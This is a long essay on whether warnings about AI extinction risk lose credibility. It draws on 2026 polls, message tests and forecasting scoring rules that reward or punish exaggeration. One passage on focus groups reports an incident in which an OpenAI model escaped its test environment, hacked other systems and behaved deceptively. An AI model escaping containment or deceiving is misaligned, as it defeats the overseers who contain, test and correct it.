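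The main reply to the charge that AI warnings are marketing is that people keep issuing them when they have no product to sell. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and three years later he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Coxon gave up his job. Weeks before a share sale, Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is an odd message for investors. Companies usually stress the safety of their own products. When Thomas Edison publicized the dangers of alternating current in the 1880s, he was criticizing a rival's technology.

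Former employees can still benefit, through attention or through shares they kept. More importantly, quitting shows that someone is worried, and worried people are the ones with a motive to exaggerate as a precaution. So the resignations are good evidence against the idea that the warnings are sales talk, but they don't show that the numbers are honest estimates.

### Have the warners been wrong before?

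Other critics group AI warnings with past panics. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calls fear of AI the latest in a series that includes overpopulation, famine and peak oil, "all of which have proven to be wrong". He includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That example weakens his argument, because a pandemic began within about a year and the World Health Organization has estimated that it caused about 15 million extra deaths in its first two years. A list of failed predictions of extinction also proves little, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

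In early 2025, one writer who shares the concerns about AI examined several of these comparisons. Victorians feared that trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electrocution by overhead wires, but no serious group of experts thought that either technology would end the world. When members of the public worried that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, physicists agreed that it was safe, but AI experts have not reached that agreement about AI. The comparison with the year 2000 computer bug is weak because programmers had spent years fixing the bug.

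The same writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody supplied one that met the writer's standard. People mostly offered calls for regulation, but someone can want a model regulated without predicting disaster. The standard was high, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the search was an informal one among followers who mostly agreed with the writer. It also turned up some real overstatement, including an activist group that had reportedly demanded the deletion of models weaker than ones already in public use. Readers of the essay added a popular social media account that had presented an experiment on AI deception misleadingly. Exaggeration is easier to find among campaigners than among the researchers whose estimates get the most attention.

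### The backlash that some warners feared

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, a researcher who supported this effort worried that it had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would hear about extinction and then see only useful products and familiar harms. By 2028 the warnings might look silly, just as the real danger was approaching. The researcher advised people warning about AI to say clearly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade.

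So far, AI has advanced faster than most of the forecasts Todd graded had predicted. The 2023 warnings did not stop the 2026 warnings from reaching a far larger audience. The feared loss of trust has appeared only mildly, among commentators. Serazio opened his essay by describing the 2023 call for a pause as if it were current, then revealed its date to suggest that the public had heard such warnings before.

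The warnings could also look foolish if AI progressed quickly. In replies to the 2023 post, one reader pointed out that AI could improve impressively and still seem harmless, and that people enjoying the benefits would then conclude that the warners had tried to stop something wonderful. Fast progress may make that reaction more likely.

Naming a date adds to the problem. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. If Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10% and correct, humanity would still have a 90% chance of being alive in 2036, in which case many people would remember his warning as a false alarm.

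## How the public has responded to AI warnings

After more than three years of prominent warnings, most Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026, shortly after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Another 22% saw very little risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

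If the public had tired of warnings, people would probably have answered the poll differently. But they may also fear AI because of films, worries about their jobs or news of AI systems misbehaving, so the poll doesn't show how much warnings still influence them. Better evidence comes from questions that pollsters have repeated over several years, and from studies that measured people's views before and after a warning.

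### Different questions, different answers

Other polls that autumn also found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about human survival. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC that asked about the pace of development. Before the September warnings, The Argument had asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

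| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
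| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% said too fast |

Fear of extinction may well have risen after the September warnings, but the increase from 27% to 73% over four months in the first three rows can't show it, because the polls used different questions. A person who puts the risk at 5%, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, could say that extinction is not likely, that the risk is significant, and that they are very concerned. That person would count as unworried in the first poll and worried in the other two.

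Questions about concern are especially hard to interpret. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, pointed out that some people may answer "how concerned are you" according to how likely they think the outcome is, and others according to how terrible it would be. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more people than AI did.

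Poll results also depend on the answers pollsters offer. In 2026, 39% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, while 53% told Quinnipiac that it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's respondents could also say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.

### Has belief in the danger faded?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause on new models, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs for the latter figure.

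This ten-point fall is the best sign of a cry-wolf effect in the polls, and it is too large to be sampling error alone. People had heard that AI might end the world, and they may have lost trust in the warnings after using chatbots for 20 months without a catastrophe. But they may also have stopped thinking about extinction as the news moved on, without trusting the warners any less. YouGov (2025) reported that concern had risen again since March of that year.

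YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If everyone had grown tired of repeated warnings, concern should have fallen in both groups.

Party politics is a better explanation. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction and opposed slowing AI down, which gives his supporters a reason to discount the warnings and his opponents a reason to believe them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence had barely moved from 46%, so the overall figure alone would not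 have shown the change.

Even so, conservatives might have become more worried if they had placed more trust in the people issuing the warnings. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

Opinion about AI's effects in general has been steadier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. After the September warnings, the figure was 53%. Those warnings were about catastrophe, so they may have had little effect on what people expected from AI in daily life.

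The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has stronger evidence of how individuals' views changed, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in February or March and again in June or July. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39.5% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area did rise over the same months, from 49% to 61%. The second survey ended in July, so it did not measure reactions to Coxon and Hubinger.

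### Worry that does not become a priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, since someone who ranks AI third still cares about it. But it is strange to think that something will probably kill everyone and still rank two other issues above it. Some respondents may not have meant "likely" literally.

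This result weakens the case for exaggeration. The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely presumably put the risk higher than the AI researcher's inflated 30%, yet about 25 of every 27 of them gave priority to two other issues. If believing that extinction is likely does not make AI a priority, hearing a larger number from a witness probably won't either. Legislators may respond differently, though, and the poll did not ask about them.

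Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger of AI will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it will take "a crisis" to make people pay attention.

The public supports precautions when pollsters ask about them directly. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. But agreeing with a pollster is easier than complying with a warning, and these polls didn't measure whether people would vote on the issue or accept slower growth or delayed medicines.

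### Believing the danger and trusting the speaker

A person can believe in a danger without trusting the people who warn of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since those shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans must hold both views.

Distrust of AI companies can increase fear of AI, because people who think the companies are reckless have more reason to worry about what they are building. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI partly to give themselves more power.

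About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Someone may believe that Amodei is sincere and still doubt his judgment, or think the warnings are marketing and fear AI for other reasons.

Surveys of trust in businesses or scientists are weak evidence of whether warnings have lost credibility. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Over the same year, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. We should expect this pattern if people believed the warnings and blamed the companies.

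ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports on a study by Dror Walter and colleagues at the Annenberg center. Americans rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. They also rated AI scientists lower for being unbiased. This lower trust could make it harder for AI researchers to convince the public of their warnings.

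AI scientists' low ratings came mainly from a worry that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. On that measure they scored 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists. A person who believed every warning about AI would also give AI scientists a low score. Climate scientists study a problem that others cause, whereas respondents rating "AI scientists" were rating the people who build the technology together with the people who warn about it.

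Climate science also shows that trust can depend on politics. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, but only 2% to 7% for AI scientists. Walter said that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". Those surveys ended in 2025. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, even an honest warner may lose half the audience.

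To find out whether people who warn about AI have lost credibility, a pollster would have to ask about particular kinds of speaker, such as a company head with shares to sell, a researcher who has resigned, or a professor with no ties to the industry. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly addresses this with a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. It uses perceived risk and trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology itself as separate predictors of support for slowing AI down. It does not include trust in the people who give the warnings.

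### Tests of what persuades people

Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI people find most compelling. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. People preferred messages about jobs most often, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk least often. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

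The researchers offer three explanations, none of which involves distrust of the speaker. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The researchers belong to campaigning groups that want to mobilize the public, so they had a reason to look for messages that work and no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to fail.

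A ranking like this can't show why people rejected a message. They may not have believed it, or they may have believed it but been moved more by the thought of losing a job. The method only compares messages with one another, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. And with three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower the average, as a single message about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme.

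The test varied the subject of the warnings but not the stated probability, so it does not directly compare 5% with 30%. But if the researchers are right about why extinction messages fail, a larger number would not solve the problem, since a 30% chance of extinction is just as unfamiliar as a 5% chance and more frightening. The result may also be out of date, because the test took place 11 months before the alarm of September 2026.

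The research firm Engagious tried to make catastrophic risk seem plausible in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Participants gave running reactions to a script, a method called a dial test. The first script, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

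Between the two rounds, more details emerged about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and dangers that people in the first round had seen as fearmongering now seemed real.

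The Engagious test is the most useful of the message tests for anyone thinking of exaggerating. Listeners who doubt a speaker are likely to doubt a higher number from that speaker too, whereas they can check an incident. But the evidence is thin. Engagious did not report how many people took part, and it had no control group. Between rounds, it also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

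*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to measuring credibility as defined here, because it records how much people's beliefs changed after one speaker argued his case. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard. A moderator then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

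The audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of the audience did not change their answers. So Soares influenced some listeners, but the audience did not simply adopt the near-certainty in his book's title.

People who already knew the arguments changed their estimates least. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about them raised their estimates, compared with about a fifth of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The simpler explanation is that people who had heard the arguments before had already taken them into account, though the pattern could also suggest that warnings lose their force with repetition.

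This self-selected audience is a poor guide to the general public, since 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares also co-wrote the study, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The study shows that a forceful warning can still persuade interested newcomers, but it did not check whether the change lasted.

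### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured whether people trust someone less after that person's prediction about AI fails. In the closest study, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged a technician who either succeeded or failed. Failure lowered all eight ratings of the technician. Among the 219 participants who judged a technician working with AI, failure reduced trust in the technician but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. However, the technician was doing a job rather than predicting a disaster.

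The missing experiment would need to separate the damage done by a false alarm from the damage done by a dishonest estimate. Researchers could describe a forecaster who gave a probability that hackers using AI would shut down a national power grid within a year, and explain that the year passed without a shutdown. They would randomly assign participants to five groups.

| Group | What the forecaster said publicly | What participants learn about the forecaster's private view |
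|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Nothing |
| B | 5% | Nothing |
| C | 30% | Nothing |
| D | 30% | Told a colleague 30% |
| E | 30% | Told a colleague 5% |

Everyone would then hear a new warning from the same forecaster. Participants would estimate the danger before and after hearing it, to measure credibility, and decide how much of a real cash bonus to spend on protection, to measure compliance. Comparing A with B would show how much an honest false alarm reduces credibility and compliance, and comparing B with C would show whether a higher number reduces them further even when people don't know it was inflated. Comparing D with E would show how much dishonesty itself reduces them. A further warning from a second forecaster could test whether one forecaster's exaggeration hurts others, as Morris's model predicts.

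The study would need about 2,000 people, 400 in each of its five groups. That would give it the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups as small as the cry-wolf effect in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, which was a fifth of a standard deviation. If the true difference were half as large, the study would need four times as many people.

A fictional forecaster whom people meet for ten minutes is still a poor substitute for a real one. *Forecasting* (2020), a long research review, reports that people rely more on their own experience of a source than on its reputation, and that they revise their trust after repeated errors. Researchers could therefore also follow a panel of the public over several years, as Annenberg does, and ask about named AI forecasters before and after their dated predictions come due. They could not randomly choose which predictions fail, but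 they could compare how trust changed in forecasters who turned out right and in those who turned out wrong. The Annenberg center reinterviewed 93% of its earlier respondents within a few months, so such a panel is practical.

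## Can honest probabilities be combined with unequal costs of error?

Researchers who follow named AI forecasters over several years will need a way to grade them. If missing a disaster is much worse than raising a false alarm, they can use scoring methods that penalize misses more but under which forecasters still do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians have developed such methods, but the most obvious way of penalizing misses more gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Forecasts of extinction are harder to grade, because nobody would be left to grade them if extinction happened.

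### Why honesty earns the best score

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the usual way to grade probability forecasts. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who says 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The score is the average penalty over many forecasts, so lower is better.

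Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* and reports *r*. The forecaster should expect a penalty of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on *r*. The second term is zero when *r* equals *p* and grows as *r* moves away from *p* in either direction. The AI researcher who believes the probability is 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 5% and 0.11 for reporting 30%.

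A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), the most popular strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is infinite if that probability was zero.

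*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and several similar sites is not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a probability much higher than the one they believed. Good Judgment recruits its superforecasters from the top 2% of Good Judgment Open's users, so a flawed rule could influence whose forecasts people later trust most.

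### What goes wrong when misses count extra

Suppose the organizer of a forecasting contest decides to multiply the penalty by *w* whenever the event happens. The penalty is then *w*(1 − *r*)² if it happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects

*wp*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to *r* is zero, which is where *wp*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*r*. The best report is therefore

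*r* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If a forecaster believes the probability is 5% and misses have a weight of 10, the best report is 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. The forecaster's expected penalty is 28% lower for reporting 34% than for reporting 5%. The contest therefore rewards exaggeration, although the organizer wanted only to take misses seriously. The researcher who believes 5% and says 30% is giving the best report for a weight of about 8. With a weight of 100, the best report is 84%.

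The formula multiplies the odds by the weight. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19, which is 34%. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved more generally that if a grader multiplies a score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by reweighting their own beliefs in the same way. Choosing a different proper score doesn't avoid the problem.

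Listeners who know the weight can undo it by dividing the odds:

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *w*(1 − *r*))

A report of 34% with a known weight of 10 on the odds converts back to 5%, so it deceives nobody. If the forecaster hides the weight, listeners will take 34% at face value. If they suspect a weight of 10 when there is none, they will cut an honest 34% to 5%. A listener who thinks the weight could be anywhere from 1 to 100 can conclude only that the forecaster's probability is between 0.5% and 34%. Averaging reports from several forecasters with different hidden weights gives a number that nobody can interpret.

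Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly undisclosed grading can go. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the price was generated, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. When Gneiting graded them by the average size of their errors, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist won. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either announce the scoring rule in advance or specify exactly which quantity they want, such as the average. For a warning, that means asking separately for the speaker's probability and for what should be done about it.

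### Putting the costs into the threshold

The forecaster can state the probability *p* honestly and leave the unequal costs to whoever decides when to act. If a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, acting is better when *wp* is greater than 1 − *p*. Solving for *p* gives the cost-loss threshold, 1/(1 + *w*). If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.

People lose nothing by switching to honest numbers if they also lower the threshold at which they act. A weighted report rises above 50% exactly when the honest probability rises above 1/(1 + *w*). With a weight of 10, acting on weighted reports above 50% therefore leads to the same decisions as acting on honest probabilities above 1/11, or about 9%.

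An honest probability also works for people who face different consequences from errors. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. An outdoor pool might close at 10%, and no single exaggerated figure would suit both. If legislators would act at 10% and the numbers they hear carry a hidden weight of 10, they will act whenever the honest probability is above 1.1%.

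Forecasting agencies sometimes adjust the probability when they could adjust the threshold. Loveday and his co-authors at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology describe how its forecasters edit summer thunderstorm forecasts for most of the tropics. Whenever the chance of rain is above 34%, forecasters raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which makes a thunderstorm icon appear in the public forecast. The Bureau could show the same icons by lowering the probability at which they appear. Like the Weather Channel's wet bias, the raised probability misleads anyone who uses it for another purpose.

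### Honest scores under which misses cost more

A grader can penalize misses more heavily than false alarms without rewarding exaggeration by attaching the extra weight to a threshold *t* instead of to outcomes. A forecast above *t* with no event is a false alarm and carries a penalty of *t*. A forecast below *t* followed by the event is a miss and carries a penalty of 1 − *t*. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty is 0.9 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm, so a miss counts nine times as much.

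A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of (1 − *p*)*t* for a forecast above the threshold *t* and *p*(1 − *t*) for one below it. The penalty for forecasting above the threshold is smaller exactly when *p* is above *t*. At the 10% threshold, the researcher who believes 5% expects a penalty of 0.045 for any forecast below 10% and 0.095 for a forecast of 30%. Exaggerating more than doubles the expected penalty, even though misses are penalized nine times as heavily as false alarms.

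With only one threshold, someone who believes 5% could say 1% or 9% and get the same score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Graders can fix this by adding up the penalties at many thresholds. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a mixture of such threshold scores, and that a mixture is strictly proper if it gives some weight to essentially every threshold. Equal weights produce the Brier score. Someone who believes 5% and says 30% is on the wrong side of every threshold between the two and gains nothing at the others.

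To make misses count for more, a grader can give extra weight to low thresholds, where a miss costs much more than a false alarm. A rule that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994 does this. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, set out his recipe:

1. Start with a symmetric proper score, such as the Brier score turned into a reward.
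2. Subtract what a forecaster would have earned by always stating some reference probability.
3. Divide by a number that gives a perfect forecast a score of 1. This number is different for forecasts above and below the reference.

With a reference of 5%, this is equivalent to giving each threshold below the reference 361 times the weight of each one above it. The table shows the expected scores under three rules for a forecaster who believes the probability is 5%. Lower is better, but the columns use different scales, so scores cannot be compared across them.

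| The forecaster says | Brier score | Brier score with misses weighted tenfold | Winkler's rule, 5% reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.490 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.454 | 0 |
| 34% | 0.132 | 0.328 | 0.09 |

Under Winkler's rule, playing the risk down to 1% is penalized about seven times as heavily as exaggerating it to 34%, but an honest forecast still has the best expected score. Winkler had a different purpose, which was to compare forecasters who face different conditions. Symmetric rules make this hard because well-calibrated forecasters expect their worst scores when the probability is near 50%. *Evaluating Probabilities* applies an asymmetric rule to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

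Proper rules can still favor some mistakes over others. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) studied forecasts that cover a range of outcomes, such as the number of Covid-19 deaths. When one forecast overstated the uncertainty and another understated it, the logarithmic score usually favored the first, while a version of the Brier score for ranges of outcomes favored the second. Switching between the two scores moved one Covid forecasting team from sixth place to second. Buchweitz and colleagues add that a proper rule strictly guarantees honesty only if the forecaster knows the true distribution, and that forecasters who expect conditions to change may gain by reporting forecasts that differ from their beliefs.

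This is less of a problem for yes-or-no events. Someone equally torn between 2% and 8% does best under any proper rule by reporting the average, 5%. The choice of rule does matter when a sponsor has to pick between two forecasters who are both wrong. If the true chance is 5%, the Brier score favors the one who says 1%, and Winkler's rule favors the one who says 34%. A sponsor who particularly fears misses can therefore choose Winkler's rule openly without giving forecasters a reason to shade their numbers.

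Sometimes the sponsor can avoid the choice. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes plotting each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere is better for users whatever their costs. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case when they compared solar flare forecasts from the US weather and ocean agency and the Korean Space Weather Agency.

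The Korean agency's average logarithmic score was infinite. A single forecast can cause this if it gives zero probability to something that then occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule treats this as an "unforgivable sin". His objection is reasonable for most purposes, but a sponsor of forecasts about extinction might well want a rule that makes it risky for anyone to call extinction impossible.

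### Grading public warnings

A weather agency often has to decide whether to issue a warning, so its yes-or-no decisions need grading too. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, recommend that the agency first decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, forecasters should warn whenever the probability is above 25%. With several warning levels, they should issue the highest level whose chance of being reached is above 25%, and the agency can penalize errors at the more dangerous levels more heavily. Following this instruction also gives forecasters their best expected score.

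Taggart and colleagues tested this on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, using warnings for more than 50 and more than 100 millimeters. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand.

| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 433 | 877 |
| Warnings not followed by at least 50 mm | 47% | 61% |
| Heavy rain days with some warning (of 524) | 44% | 66% |
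| Average penalty (× 1,000) | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The meteorologists caught many more of the dangerous days and raised many more false alarms. The difference between the two penalties was not statistically significant. But the meteorologists had overstated the chance of heavy rain, and they would have scored 7% better by warning only when their stated probability was above 34%, instead of 25%. Inflated probabilities therefore made their warnings worse, even though misses counted three times as heavily as false alarms.

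Many agencies use measures that encourage odder behavior. The Bureau's fire-weather targets are to catch at least 70% of events and to keep the false alarm ratio at or below 40%. If forecasters near the end of the year have caught plenty of fires but raised too many false alarms, their best way to meet the targets is to stop warning unless a fire is nearly certain, however much harm a missed fire would do. Under another popular measure, the Gerrity score, forecasters do best by warning whenever the probability is higher than the event's usual frequency. For an event that happens less than 1% of the time, the score therefore rewards warning at 1%, just because the event is rare. A 1% threshold may be right for a terrible event, but it should be chosen because of the harm the event would do.

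When agencies set the threshold for issuing a warning, Taggart and colleagues also want them to consider how over-warning destroys trust. Agencies can then raise the threshold to account for the cry-wolf effect without changing the probability they state.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

The public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official.

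Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why this practice rewards forecasters who exaggerate. If graders look only at cases where the disaster happened, the penalty for a forecast *r* is always (1 − *r*)², so a forecaster does best by always saying 100%. This is the weighted score from earlier with infinite weight on misses. A forecaster who privately thinks the risk is small then has to choose between an honest forecast and a good reputation.

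Their simulation shows how far this can go. It compared three forecasters over 10,000 cases. The perfect forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, another always predicted the long-run average, and the "extremist" added a large constant error to the perfect forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error.

| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
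|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when only extreme outcomes counted. This reversal happened when the outcome was hard to predict, whereas the perfect forecaster did best even on the extreme cases when most of the outcome was predictable. Journalists should therefore be most careful about praising people who alone predicted an extreme event in fields where prediction is weak, and AI catastrophe is surely one of them. If a serious AI accident happened next year, the people who had given the highest probabilities would look wisest, whether they had good reasons or had simply exaggerated.

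Lerch and colleagues recommend grading all the forecasts, including those made on uneventful days. Graders who care most about extremes can put extra weight on thresholds, which generally ranked the perfect forecaster first again in the simulation. But in further tests these weighted scores were not clearly better than the ordinary logarithmic score at identifying the right forecast, so grading every forecast matters more than using a specialized score.

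### When nobody is left to settle the score

With extinction, the bias is in the opposite direction. Forecasters can be scored only if people survive, so the only possible penalty is *r*², and the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes. The weighted formula gives the same answer when *w* is zero. A contest that promised to grade extinction forecasts at the end of the century would therefore encourage understatement, even with a proper scoring rule.

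This effect would be weaker for a catastrophe that killed only some people. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster is 5% likely and that they would have an even chance of surviving it to be scored. A miss then counts half as much, and the report with the best expected score is about 2.6%.

For small probabilities, this incentive is weak. A forecaster who says 0% instead of 5% avoids a penalty of 0.0025 if everyone survives. At $100 per point, that would be worth 25 cents. Forecasters who join such a contest because they worry about extinction are unlikely to lie for 25 cents. The bigger problem is that the score gives them almost no reason to think hard or be accurate.

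In theory, an organizer could solve the problem by paying in advance. Suppose the stake is $1,000 and *r* is the risk the forecaster reports. The organizer pays the forecaster $1,000 × (2*r* − *r*²) today, and the forecaster pays back $1,000 × 2*r* if people survive. Someone who believes the risk is 5% and reports 5% receives $97.50 and will probably owe $100, for an expected gain of $2.50. If the same person reports 30%, they receive $510 and will probably owe $600, for an expected loss of $60. The arithmetic is the same as the Brier score's, so an honest report has the highest expected payoff. But the payment is also a loan, and people who need cash now, or don't expect to repay it, have a reason to exaggerate. Over decades, almost everyone would have such a reason, so the scheme could work only for short periods.

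*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. A workable score would be valuable because the two groups disagree this much and we can't use an ordinary scoring rule to find out in time which was closer.

### Predicting other forecasters

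Other people's forecasts can substitute for the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organizer can pay within days. If forecasters expect the other team to work carefully and report honestly, their best guess about the other team's answer is their own best guess about the truth.

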